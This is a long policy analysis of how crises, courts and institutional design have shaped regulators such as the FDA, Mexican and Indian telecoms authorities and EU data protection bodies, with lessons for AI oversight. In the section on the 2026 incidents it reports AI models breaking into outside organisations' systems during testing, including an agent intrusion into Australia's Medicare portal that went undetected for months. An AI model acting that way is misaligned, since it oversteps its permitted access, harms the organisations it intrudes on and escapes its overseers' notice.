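The second disaster, caused by thalidomide, happened mostly abroad. Many pregnant women took the sedative for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States. Newspapers reported her refusal in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed a law that ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

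The thalidomide scandal was about safety, but the requirement that manufacturers prove their drugs were effective came from a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced the year before, after an investigation that began with drug prices. Legislators under pressure to act quickly used a proposal that already existed. Bills already in circulation are therefore a good guide to the powers an oversight body might gain after a future crisis.

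These cases are famous because the laws changed, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often disasters lead to new powers. Two mining disasters in West Virginia give a fairer comparison. After an explosion killed 12 miners at the Sago mine in January 2006, Congress passed a law in less than six months that strengthened safety requirements and raised penalties. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29. A bill to give inspectors more power failed in the House that December, and Congress passed no comparable law.

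Other disasters have also led to little change. In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax. Congress made it free for consumers to freeze their credit files, but did not give the FTC a general power to fine companies for poor data security. After an explosion at a Texas fertiliser depot killed 15 people in 2013, the Environmental Protection Agency took until January 2017 to tighten its rules on chemical accidents. The next administration repealed most of the changes in 2019.

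A crisis can even lead lawmakers to abolish a regulator. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised American savings and loan associations, hundreds of which failed in the 1980s. Congress abolished the board in 1989 and divided its work among other bodies, including a new Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress abolished that office too after the 2008 financial crisis.

Much seems to depend on whom politicians blame. In 1937 the FDA could plausibly say it lacked the power to prevent the deaths, so Congress gave it more. The Bank Board already had power over the institutions that failed, so Congress blamed the board.

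### The response to the AI incidents of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI models broke into outside organisations' computers during testing, have so far led to more money and proposals than new legal powers. Britain has responded most visibly, with the government giving the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million in October and tabling its amendment on inspections and tests. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that ministers also want to amend the same bill to cover loss of control over AI, with serious incidents and near misses to be reported and reviewed. The institute and the country's cybersecurity centre will help work out how to contain such incidents.

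Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that it matters which organisations a reporting duty covers and how the law defines "frontier" and "incident". Companies also have to notice an incident before they can report it. Baker argued that they need to monitor what their AI agents are doing, because an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose.

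The EU AI Office's powers took effect within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, but legislators had set the date in 2024, and the Commission had proposed the amending law in 2025, also before the incidents. Since August, the incidents have affected how the Office uses its powers, as its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show. They have not yet led to new powers, and the 38 extra enforcement posts still depend on the 2027 budget.

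In the United States, the House science committee approved its bill on the testing centre in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC used powers it already had. By early December, Congress had not given any federal body the power to make companies submit their models for testing.

Uuk cites voter surveys suggesting that concerns about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November. From January, a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress. By Lewis's estimates, divided government should make the abolition of the American testing centre less likely in 2027 and 2028. It could also make new powers harder to pass. The laws of 1938, 1962 and 2006 all passed when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, although one party also controlled both when the government failed to act after Upper Big Branch.

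The incidents may still have an effect. Only five months had passed by early December, and the 1938 law came about eight months after the elixir deaths. But the known damage consists mainly of intrusions into computer systems, which are less likely than deaths to keep legislators' attention. Britain is best placed to create new powers because a suitable bill is already before parliament. There is perhaps a 50 percent chance that by the end of 2027 it will have a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. The incidents probably helped to prompt the October amendment, so a forecaster who has already raised the British estimate because of the amendment should not raise it again because of the incidents.

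The AI Office had no enforcement powers when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so politicians had little reason to blame it. That could change if a model causes serious harm in 2027 and the Office has not used its powers to evaluate that model. Members of the European Parliament may then ask whether the Office needs more staff, or whether another body should do its job.

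## Telecoms: four decades of new regulators

Telecoms offers one of the largest sets of past cases for judging new AI authorities. Until the 1980s, most countries ran their telephone networks as state monopolies. Governments then began to sell these companies and admit competitors, and set up regulators to control prices and make the old monopoly connect its rivals' calls. Britain founded its regulator, Oftel, in 1984. About a dozen countries had a separate telecoms regulator in 1990, and more than 150 had one by 2010. *Telecommunications liberalization and regulatory governance* (Gutiérrez and Berg, 2000) counts eight new commissions between 1985 and 1995 in a sample of 19 Latin American and Caribbean countries.

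These regulators are easier to compare than most public bodies because they had similar tasks and started within a few years of each other. Each also faced one large company that knew far more than the regulator did about the cost of running the network. In Mexico in about 2012, the América Móvil group had 70 percent of the mobile market and 79.6 percent of fixed lines, according to Oxford Business Group's *Mexico*.

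Much of the research is about whether regulators encouraged investment, because governments wanted them to do this as well as control companies. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, found that European governments created independent regulators partly to make their promises to investors more credible. Economists therefore often measured success by the number of telephone lines, which is only indirect evidence that a regulator could make a company obey.

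### Courts and credible promises

A phone company cannot dig up its cables and take them elsewhere. Once the network is built, a government can win votes by forcing prices too low to recover the cost of building it, and the company will keep operating as long as it covers its daily expenses. Investors who expect this will not build the network. Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, argued that this risk explained why developing countries had sold many factories but few utilities.

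Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecoms regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that different regulatory systems could work well as long as something stopped officials from acting arbitrarily. Without such a restraint, companies did not make long-term investments.

Courts can provide the restraint, but only in ways that suit the country's legal system. Where judges usually defer to the government on administrative decisions but enforce contracts, a detailed licence may protect a company better than a general law. Jamaica used such a licence, which left the regulator little control over prices or investment and assured the company a high rate of return. When Argentina sold its network, the government kept wide discretion, and Spiller notes that only three outside investors wanted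 to buy.

Spiller and Sampson described widespread public controversy over Jamaica's rigid licence, even though the sector was performing reasonably well, and Spiller thought a future government might want to renegotiate it. Investment does not always require formal guarantees. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) found that investment in Britain jumped even though the constitution gave companies no protection from the regulator's discretion.

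AI companies face a similar question when they decide how much to spend on compliance. A lab has reason to hire safety engineers and redesign its testing if it expects a rule to last, but waiting is cheaper if it expects the legislature to postpone the rule, as the EU did with its high-risk rules. An authority's credibility therefore depends partly on whether legislators leave its rules alone.

### What a separate regulator adds

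*An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 1999) tested whether privatisation worked better with a separate regulator, meaning an agency that no ministry directly controlled. It used data on 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997 and compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries could not produce the results. It also controlled for factors including income, population and the risk of expropriation.

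| Outcome | Sample average | Change with privatisation, no separate regulator | Change with privatisation, separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main lines per 100 people | 4.45 | −1.45 | −0.21 |
| Payphones per million people | 816 | −220 | +648 |
| Connection capacity, in lines per 100 people | 5.30 | −1.48 | +0.09 |

Countries that privatised without a regulator had 1.45 fewer lines per 100 people than the model otherwise predicted, a shortfall of about a third of the average. Most of that shortfall disappeared in countries that privatised with a regulator. Where the incumbent remained state-owned, a separate regulator had no clear connection with the number of lines. Competition was the most consistent influence, and each additional mobile operator not owned by the incumbent was associated with about 0.2 more lines per 100 people.

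The measure of regulation was 1 if a country had a separate agency and 0 if it did not, so a regulator that existed only on paper counted as much as a strong one. Wallsten wanted future studies to record each regulator's budget, staff and enforcement powers.

Gutiérrez (2003), in *The Effect of Endogenous Regulation on Telecommunications Expansion and Efficiency*, used a more detailed index for 22 Latin American and Caribbean countries from 1980 to 1997. A regulatory system gained points if the regulator was separate from the phone company, independent, accountable and transparent, if it had a clear role, and if the system was based on legislation rather than a government decree. Countries with higher scores expanded their networks more and ran them more efficiently. Past performance also had a strong effect of its own, so some of a regulator's apparent success may have begun before it existed.

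Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *A Study of Interconnect Rates in EU Telecommunications*, came closer to measuring a regulator's own decisions. They studied the price a new phone company paid the incumbent to connect a call. A high price protects the incumbent and benefits a government that owns shares in it. They scored regulators in the 15 countries then in the EU on 12 formal features, including fixed terms, adequate staff and functions not shared with ministers. They then compared the scores with 101 annual price observations from 1997 to 2003.

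In the preferred estimate, a fully state-owned incumbent could charge 0.38 eurocents a minute more than a fully private one when the regulator had the average independence score of 6.45. That was more than a third of the average price of 1.07 eurocents. One additional protective feature reduced the difference by 0.34 eurocents, almost eliminating it. Where the incumbent was fully private, the regulator's formal independence had little or no effect on the price.

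Formal independence may still matter for AI oversight even though governments rarely own AI labs outright, because a government can also want to protect a private company that employs voters or promises to build a data centre. Edwards and Waverman acknowledge that lobbying could have this effect. They cite research on American states, where phone companies are private, which found that prices depended partly on whether regulators were elected or appointed. France is a closer parallel to their main result, since its public investment bank owns shares in the AI developer Mistral. The AI Office in Brussels supervises Mistral's general-purpose models, which reduces this conflict of interest.

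### Whether good government explains the results

The studies agree that regulators tend to work better when something protects them from political pressure, and that the benefit depends on the industry and country. The main doubt is whether better regulators cause better phone service. A country with honest courts and capable officials will probably create a better regulator, but it might also have had better phone service without one. Wallsten suggests that the variable for a separate regulator mostly measures a government's willingness to reform.

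Comparing each country with itself removes the effect of courts that have always been good, but not the effect of a new government that improves many things at once. Causation can also run backwards. In Wallsten's results, countries that had passed telecoms reform laws had about one fewer line per 100 people, most likely because poor service had prompted the reform.

Edwards and Waverman suspect the opposite bias, because countries with weak traditions of independence tend to compensate with stronger statutes. A simple comparison would then understate a statute's effect. In 2003 Britain scored only 5.75 out of 12 and Italy 10.25, yet most industry experts considered Britain the EU's benchmark for independent telecoms regulation. Edwards and Waverman used a statistical correction for such problems, but they built it from the independence scores themselves, so it offers limited protection against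 a hidden common cause.

Miguel Montoya and Francesc Trillas studied how governments in Latin America and the Caribbean treated regulators in practice. Their 2007 paper, *The measurement of the independence of telecommunications regulatory agencies in Latin America*, considered both regulators' legal protection and how often their heads were replaced. *The degree of commitment to regulator independence*, which covers 23 countries from 1990 to 2004, found that legal scores alone seemed to understate how much independence helps. Their later work, *Independent regulators*, estimated that independence had a positive but modest effect on the number of phone connections.

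*Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice in Latin American and Caribbean Countries* (Trillas and Montoya, 2011) argues that legal independence "does not solve, but it relocates" the problem of commitment. A government that creates an independent regulator because it might break a promise not to interfere with prices might also break its promise not to interfere with the regulator.

Researchers also cannot rely on regulators' own accounts of their independence. Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda relay Wallsten's warning that regulators may have reasons to claim independence they lack.

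### Mexico: a weak regulator, a strong one and abolition

Mexico sold its telephone monopoly, Telmex, in 1990 but did not create a telecoms regulator until 1996. The new Federal Telecommunications Commission, Cofetel, soon had a head and staff, which put it at stage 2, but it shared authority with the communications ministry. Critics called this arrangement the "double window". On important matters Cofetel gave an opinion and the ministry decided, so a company that lost at one body could try again at the other. The ministry also imposed the fines.

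Companies could also go to court, where a procedure called the *amparo* allowed a judge to suspend an official decision while considering whether it violated the company's constitutional rights. Even a company that expected to lose could gain years of delay. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, concluded in its 2012 review that the procedure had in practice made it impossible to regulate the market and given the incumbent a strong incentive to file more suits.

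The OECD estimated that high prices and weak competition cost Mexican consumers $129 billion between 2005 and 2009. América Móvil responded by sponsoring a collection of papers on the OECD's review, according to PYMNTS's *Bringing in the Academic Support Troops*. The exact cost is therefore contested, and some of the company's lawsuits may have been justified. But Cofetel had clearly failed to enforce its orders against the company it most needed to regulate.

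A pact between Mexico's three main parties made a constitutional reform possible in 2013. The reform replaced Cofetel with the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), which could impose fines itself and did not answer to the ministry. Companies could still sue, but judges could no longer suspend the institute's decisions while a case was pending. The institute began work in September 2013. In March 2014 it declared América Móvil dominant and ordered it to share its network with competitors, so the institute reached stage 5 within six months.

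The new regulator had visible effects. The OECD (2017) found substantial progress and attributed much of it to the reform. Faccio and Zingales note that the estimated wealth of Carlos Slim, whose family controls América Móvil, fell from $79.6 billion in 2014 to $47.1 billion in 2016, at least partly because new regulations had hurt the company's shares. The peso also lost much of its value against the dollar in those years, so regulation explains only some of the fall. Still, investors' reaction is better evidence than the institute's own annual reports, because investors stood to lose money if they misjudged the institute.

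One of the institute's setbacks in court also confirmed its authority. The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that Congress could not bar Telcel, América Móvil's mobile company, from charging rivals to connect their calls, because only the institute could set that price.

The institute then declined over several years. By the time President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed folding it into a ministry in 2021, he had stopped nominating commissioners. doc.surf's *Telecommunications Regulatory Commission* reports that only three of the seven seats were filled by 2024. After that year's election, the governing coalition had the two-thirds majority it needed to remove the institute from the constitution. According to TVyVideo, the 2025 budget cut the institute's funding by 70.2 percent to 500 million pesos, enough to finish its work and pay off its staff. That implies an earlier budget of nearly 1.7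 billion pesos.

In mid-2025 the institute fined Telcel about 1.8 billion pesos over exclusive deals with shops that sold its SIM cards. It had become strong enough to issue a large penalty, but it closed a few months later, before it could finish defending the fine on appeal.

A law published in July 2025 created the successor, the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission, inside an agency of the executive branch (Mexico Business News, *Telecom Reform Published; IFT to Be Dissolved*). The interior ministry sent the Senate nominations for all five commissioners on 7 October (Secretaría de Gobernación, *Designación de personas comisionadas del Pleno de la Comisión Reguladora de Telecomunicaciones* (2025)). Senators approved them 74 to 33 a week later (Alarcón, *Senate Ratifies New Telecommunications Regulatory Commission* (2025)).

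The new commission's law ties fines to a company's revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *Mexico*. But the commission has the same legal status Cofetel had, and other authorities have taken over competition cases (Pérez-Llorca, *Reconfiguration of the Telecommunications Sector*, 2025). A forecast for the commission should therefore start closer to Cofetel's record than to the institute's, despite the large fines in its statute.

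### India: court defeats and a new law

India created the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) in 1997. Its members had five-year terms, and the government could not dismiss them for misconduct without an inquiry by the Supreme Court. These provisions would have earned it a high score on an index of formal independence.

The authority's main opponent was the government's own Department of Telecommunications, which ran most of the telephone network, issued licences to its private competitors and made telecoms policy. The authority confronted it in 1999 by ordering large changes to call and line-rental prices, including cuts to the long-distance charges that had earned the department much of its money. By the usual signs, the authority had reached stage 5 two years after it was created.

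But the courts read the authority's powers narrowly. In 1998 the Delhi High Court held that the government could license a state-owned company to offer mobile service without first getting the authority's recommendation. In January 2000 the same court struck down the authority's rules for sharing revenue from calls between fixed and mobile phones, ruling that it could not change the terms of existing licences. The authority had staff and determination, but the statute did not clearly give it power over the decisions that mattered most to competitors.

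The government responded with an ordinance the same month, and Parliament soon made it law. The law let the authority set the terms on which companies connect calls, even if their licences set different terms. It also required the government to ask for the authority's recommendations before issuing new licences, although the government could still reject that advice. A specialist tribunal took over disputes, with appeals only to the Supreme Court.

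The regulator gained clearer powers but lost formal independence under the same law. The law removed every member of the first authority, limited their successors' terms to three years, and let the government dismiss them for misconduct without a Supreme Court inquiry.

The rebuilt authority could make large companies change their conduct. In February 2016 it banned mobile operators from charging different prices for different online content. Facebook, which had been offering Indians free access to a selection of websites, withdrew the service within days. Three months later the Supreme Court struck down one of the authority's rules, which would have made operators compensate customers for dropped calls.

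Large penalties still depend on the government. In October 2016 the authority recommended fines totalling 30.5 billion rupees, then about $450 million, against three operators it accused of denying connections to a new competitor. The department did not demand the money until 2021, after two of the three had merged, and the companies challenged the demands. In nearly three decades, the authority has often changed the market but has not reached stage 6 through its own penalties.

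### Which early signals were reliable

In both Mexico and India, the best early signal was who could impose a penalty. Cofetel's founding rules and the Indian statute left this power with the government, which limited both regulators for as long as the arrangement lasted. The EU AI Office is better placed because it is part of the Commission, which can fine model providers without asking a ministry. The French plan to divide supervision among existing regulators carries more risk of a "double window", where companies must deal with more than one authority on the same matter.

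Whether an order stayed in force during an appeal was almost as informative. Mexican companies used suspensions to delay Cofetel for years, and the institute progressed quickly once judges could no longer grant them. In the EU, an appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, but a company can ask a judge to suspend it. If the first AI developer to receive a binding order obtains a suspension, forecasters should lower their estimates for the next few years, even if the Commission eventually wins.

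Early court defeats were harder to interpret. The Indian authority's defeat in January 2000 led to a stronger law almost immediately, while Mexico took 17 years to replace Cofetel. The legislature's response was more informative than the ruling. If a court decides that the AI Act does not cover models in testing, the next thing to watch for is a Commission proposal to amend it. The speed of the 2026 amending law suggests that the EU could close such a gap fairly quickly if governments wanted to.

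The secure terms given to the Indian authority's first members were a misleading sign, since a new law removed them all after three years. So was the authority's early activity, because its orders rested on powers that the courts had not yet tested. The Mexican institute's constitutional status helped it act against América Móvil but did not guarantee its survival. Spiller observed in 1992 that a brief period of political unity gives unstable countries an unusual chance to build credible regulation. A broad coalition created the Mexican institute in such a period, and another large majority abolished it 11 years later.

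The unfilled seats were a better warning. They were visible well before the vote to abolish the institute, and forecasters didn't have to interpret politicians' motives, because a commission with only three of its seven seats filled is weaker whatever the reason. The budget cut was less useful to forecasters because it came after the government had decided to close the institute.

Mexico and India are extreme cases, so a forecaster who looked only at them would probably overestimate how often courts severely weaken regulators or governments abolish them.

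### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Compliance with price and access rules is much easier to check than the safety of an AI model. A regulator can read a price list. A new phone company knows at once if the incumbent refuses to connect its calls, has a commercial reason to complain, and can usually supply the evidence. People at risk from an unsafe model may not know that it exists, and a competitor's own products may have the same weakness. Telecoms regulators were therefore much more likely to detect breaches than a similar AI authority would be, so their records probably overstate how often it would succeed.

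The record of telecoms regulators is a reasonable guide to the enforcement of AI disclosure rules, but a poor guide to judgements about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. An official can check whether a provider has published a summary of its training data about as easily as whether a phone company has published its prices. Companies that build products on another company's model also resemble the new phone companies, because they need information from a larger supplier and can complain if they do not get it.

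Telecoms companies also cannot leave the country. Spiller's argument about expropriation depends on networks that have little use elsewhere and serve mainly domestic customers. An AI developer can train a model in one country, run it in another and withhold it from a third. A small country that threatens a large fine may lose access to the model, and its government may press the regulator to back down to prevent that. A developer's threat to withdraw is less credible against the EU, because few companies would want to give up such a large market. A forecaster using telecoms cases should therefore lower the estimate more for a small country's AI authority than for the EU's AI Office.

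Phone companies usually need a licence and a share of the radio spectrum, which a regulator or ministry can withhold before any dispute begins. Most AI companies need no permission to release a model. The AI Office can restrict a model or keep it off the market, but it must justify each decision, whereas a telecoms authority can attach conditions when it grants a licence.

Technology also changes faster in AI than in telecoms. After a five-year interconnection dispute, the cables were the same and the service was similar. AI companies often replace their leading models within a year, so an order about a particular model may be obsolete before a court rules on it. Mexico could repair its telecoms regulation after 17 years because América Móvil was still dominant and still charging for the same kind of service, but the AI industry would have become a different one by then.

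## Data protection: strong laws and uneven enforcement

Europe's data protection authorities are the closest comparison for the authorities that enforce the EU AI Act. Both groups apply a single EU law in many countries, and against many of the same companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, lets data protection authorities demand information, enter premises, ban a company from using personal data and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

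These powers are nearly identical across the EU, so they cannot explain why some authorities have fined companies billions of euros and others almost nothing. Part of the explanation is where companies have their European headquarters. Under the "one-stop shop" rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads any case about the company's cross-border data processing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore leads most cases against Google, Meta and TikTok, and Luxembourg's authority leads those against Amazon. The lead authority has to show its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If any of them object and cannot reach agreement with the lead authority, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities have a seat, makes a binding decision.

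### Fines by country

The Board's figures for 2025, reported in Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*, show how differently authorities use the same powers.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €531 million | €133 million |
| France | 84 | €486 million | €5.8 million |
| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,300 |
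| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €865 |

Slovakia imposed more than 100 times as many fines as Ireland, but their total value was less than a thousandth of Ireland's. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* puts the total fines from all authorities at €1.15 billion, of which Ireland and France together accounted for about 88 percent.

About €475 million of the French total came from decisions against Google and the clothing retailer Shein over cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. Cookies fall under an older EU law that has no one-stop shop, so France could fine Google on its own. For most other uses of data, it has to wait for Ireland. When forecasting what an authority will do, it therefore helps to check which companies it can pursue without another country's help, as well as its powers and budget.

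Authorities also varied widely in how long they took to impose a large fine. The table lists the first fine of at least €25 million in each of six countries.

| Country | Company | Fine | Announced | Months after the GDPR took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Google | €50 million | January 2019 | 8 |
| Italy | TIM | €27.8 million | February 2020 | 20 |
| Germany | H&M | €35.3 million | October 2020 | 28 |
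| Luxembourg | Amazon | €746 million | July 2021 | 38 |
| Ireland | WhatsApp | €225 million | September 2021 | 39 |
| Netherlands | Uber | €290 million | August 2024 | 75 |

France acted quickly partly because Google's Irish office did not yet control the relevant data, so the French authority had no lead authority to wait for. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020, and in 2022 it upheld cookie fines against Google and Amazon. The French authority had therefore reached stage 6 about four years after the GDPR took effect, although it had existed since 1978 and some of the penalties were based on the older law.

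Most authorities started more slowly. When *DPAs on the ground* surveyed them in early 2020, seven had not imposed any fines under the GDPR. Some had received fewer than 1,000 complaints, while Germany and the United Kingdom had each received more than 60,000. But the authorities disagreed about what counts as a complaint, so these numbers are a poor measure of workload.

### Shortages of money and staff

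In 2021 only 18 percent of data protection authorities considered their budget sufficient, and only 14 percent thought they had enough staff, according to Alston Privacy. EDPB (2023) warned that resources were not growing as fast as the authorities' responsibilities. Because most authorities complain about resources, and all of them have a reason to, such complaints do little to distinguish weak authorities from strong ones.

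The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 heads and senior staff of data protection authorities in all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023 for a study published in 2024. Interviewees in only six countries thought they had enough staff to carry out their duties. In at least eight authorities, interviewees said that technology specialists left for private companies after the authority had trained them. One authority had only two IT experts. Travel costs prevented two others from investigating outside the capital.

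The FRA study also explains how a shortage of staff weakens enforcement. The GDPR obliges authorities to deal with every complaint, even trivial ones, so many assign their staff to complaints first and have little time for investigations on their own initiative. An authority can then appear active without examining the most harmful practices, which the public may not know about. This may be less of a problem for national AI authorities, because the AI Act requires them to take complaints into account but does not give every complainant the same right to a response.

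FRA did not check what interviewees said, and some disagreed. In two authorities, legal officers said they lacked the resources to open some investigations, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. An independent audit is better evidence of a shortage than an authority's own statement. One such audit found that Lithuania's authority needed twice as many staff. Better management can also shorten delays. Denmark's authority took two to four years to process a case in 2015 and less than a year in 2022, after mapping its procedures and removing unnecessary steps.

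### Ireland's Data Protection Commission

Ireland's commission has grown quickly, although it started from very little.

| Year | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €1.9 million | About 30 |
| 2018 | €11.7 million | About 110 |
| 2020 | €16.9 million | About 145 |
| 2025 | €29.1 million | 295 |

The Data Protection Commission asked the government for an extra €5.9 million for 2020 and received €1.6 million. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that funding rose by about €1 million in 2025, or less than 4 percent, while new cases rose by 45 percent to 16,160. The commission closed 11,734 cases that year, so its backlog grew by more than 4,000.

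For several years the commission was known mainly for doing little. It did not fine a large technology company until December 2020, more than two and a half years after the GDPR took effect, when it fined Twitter €450,000. In 2021 the European Parliament called for legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the law, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The commission disputed how its critics counted cases.

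Its reputation has since changed. The Irish Examiner's *More than half of European fines for data breaches came from Ireland* describes large Irish fines as routine now that investigations lasting several years are ending. The commission has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer*, and €4.04 billion in total since 2018. SayMine's *DLA Piper report puts 2025 GDPR fines at about €1.2 billion* gives a total of €7.1 billion for all the countries surveyed, so Ireland's share is about 57 percent. The commission's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023 is still the largest under the GDPR.

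Much of this severity came from other countries. By December 2023 the Board had settled nine ordinary disputes between authorities, eight of them about Irish draft decisions. Five of the Irish cases allow a comparison between the fine Ireland had proposed and the one it imposed after the Board's decision.

| Case | Irish proposal | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
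| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalised advertising (2023) | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, personalised advertising (2023) | €18 million to €23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook, transfers of data to the US (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

Ireland's commission had proposed at most €109 million in fines in these five cases but imposed about €1.8 billion. The €1.7 billion difference is 42 percent of all the fines it has ever issued. In the two advertising cases, the Board also rejected the commission's view that Meta could legally rely on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising. The commission went to court to challenge the Board's instruction to investigate Meta more widely, and lost in January 2025.

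The commission may have become stricter since then. It imposed €652 million in fines in 2024 and €531 million in 2025. The 2024 total included €310 million for LinkedIn and €251 million for Meta, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*. According to McCann FitzGerald, the Board issued no binding decisions in either year, which the Board interprets as a sign that authorities agree more often. Irish officials probably also learned what the Board would accept and proposed higher fines from the start.

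Very little of the money has reached the Irish state. A fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and companies have appealed most of the large ones. TikTok is contesting its €530 million fine from 2025, and WhatsApp's challenge to its 2021 fine was still unresolved in early 2026. Irish press reports have put the sum collected at about €20 million, or 0.5 percent of the total. The remaining fines may still be upheld, but the courts have yet to review most of the commission's work, so the commission has probably not reached stage 6.

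New rules may make cross-border cases faster. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a regulation that sets common steps and deadlines from 2 April 2027. The regulation generally gives lead authorities 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more for complex cases, but it does not limit how long companies can spend in court.

### Would a forecast made in 2020 have been right?

In 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had about 145 people to oversee most of the largest technology companies in Europe. A forecaster could have correctly predicted from this that it would finish few large cases and take years over each. Even in 2025, with twice the staff, it completed only four large-scale inquiries.

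The forecaster would almost certainly have been wrong about the size of the fines. Budgets limit the number of investigations much more than the size of each fine, because a fine of €1 billion takes little more work to calculate than one of €50 million. The Board could also overrule a cautious lead authority, a power it first used in November 2020. If other bodies can push an authority towards tougher decisions, the forecast for it should be higher than its own leadership would suggest.

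Comparing countries by resources would have produced worse errors. Jackson and Roe measured the staff of securities regulators per inhabitant. On the same basis, Luxembourg spent roughly €11 on its data protection authority around 2020, Ireland €3.40, Germany €1.10 and France €0.30. Yet a court has annulled Luxembourg's largest fine, most of Ireland's are still under appeal, and France, which spent the least, had several large penalties upheld by 2022. Luxembourg and Ireland spend more per inhabitant because they supervise companies with customers across the EU.

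Total budgets are no better as a measure. Germany's 18 authorities had a combined €94.8 million in 2021, according to Alston Privacy, about five times as much as Ireland's commission, but they were responsible for leading cases against few of the largest companies. Staff per company is again the better measure, and Ireland had very few staff for each company.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office directly supervises providers of the most powerful models, so their supervision does not depend on one country's authority. However, the Office cannot count on a board of other regulators to increase its fines. The Office's safety and compliance teams had 72 people in July 2026, half as many as the Irish commission had in 2020, although the commission's staff also answered thousands of complaints from the public. If the Office resembles the Irish commission, it will issue a few large decisions several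 years after the events and then face long appeals.

### Independence in court, and Belgium's dispute

EU law requires data protection authorities to act with "complete independence", and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted those words strictly. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because state governments could supervise the authorities that oversaw data protection at private companies. The Court held that the risk of political influence was enough, even without proof that any government had interfered, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please the government.

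In 2012, the Court ruled against Austria over the independence of its data protection authority. The federal official who ran the authority's daily business still answered to superiors in the civil service, its staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had a right to information about its work. FRA quotes the Court's conclusion that giving an authority equipment and staff must not compromise its independence.

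Hungary's case concerned the dismissal of its data protection commissioner, András Jóri. In January 2012 the government replaced his office with a new authority, ending his six-year term more than two and a half years early. The Court ruled in April 2014 that this had broken EU law. By then Jóri had been out of office for 27 months and his original term had only a few months left, so the ruling came too late to protect him, though it may deter other governments.

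National AI authorities have weaker protection. The AI Act requires them to exercise their powers independently and impartially but does not use the phrase "complete independence", so a government could argue that the rulings do not apply to an AI authority inside a ministry. Where a data protection authority also enforces parts of the AI Act, its stronger position under the GDPR should help protect its independence.

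Belgium's data protection authority shows that conflicts of interest can arise even under a strict law. Frank Robben, a senior official who had designed many of the state's databases, also sat on the authority's body that advises on draft laws. Two of the authority's directors, Alexandra Jaspar and Charlotte Dereppe, complained to parliament about its lack of independence. In June 2021 the European Commission opened a case against Belgium because some of the authority's members were not free from outside influence. Jaspar resigned that December, and Robben left early in 2022. In July 2022 parliament dismissed both Dereppe and the authority's chairman, David Stevens.

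Some enforcement continued during the dispute. In February 2022 the authority fined IAB Europe, an advertising industry group, €250,000 over the consent pop-ups on a large share of European websites. A separate chamber decides such cases, which probably helped. By 2025 the authority had a new chairman, Koen Gorissen, as the EDPB's annual report shows. A forecaster who used only the turnover rate would have treated all these departures alike, even though Robben's exit removed a conflict of interest and Dereppe's dismissal may have discouraged other officials from reporting one.

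### Countries that passed a law and waited

The EU's data protection authorities already existed when the GDPR took effect, and most had decades of experience under earlier laws. Elsewhere, some countries have passed a data protection law and then taken years to set up an authority to enforce it. *Global Data Privacy 2021* (Greenleaf, 2021) counted 145 countries with data privacy laws, 133 of which provided for a specialised authority. Thirteen of those 133, or about 10 percent, had not yet established one. The share was similar in Africa, where TechTrendsKE's *39 African Nations Enact Data Laws, 34 Form Regulators* implies that 13 percent of countries with a law had no regulator.

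These figures make delay look rarer than it is, because they include countries that passed their laws decades ago. A rough correction treats the countries without an authority as a queue. When a queue is stable,

number waiting = new arrivals per year × average wait in years

Greenleaf, in *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, calculates that countries have passed their first data privacy laws at an average rate of 3.3 a year since 1973 and 5.4 a year since 2020. With 13 countries still waiting for an authority, the average wait is between 2.4 years (13 / 5.4) and 3.9 years (13 / 3.3). These estimates are approximate because the rate has varied and a few governments may never set up their authority, but they suggest that a delay of two to four years is normal.

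| Country | Law passed | Head or members in post | Date from which companies must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
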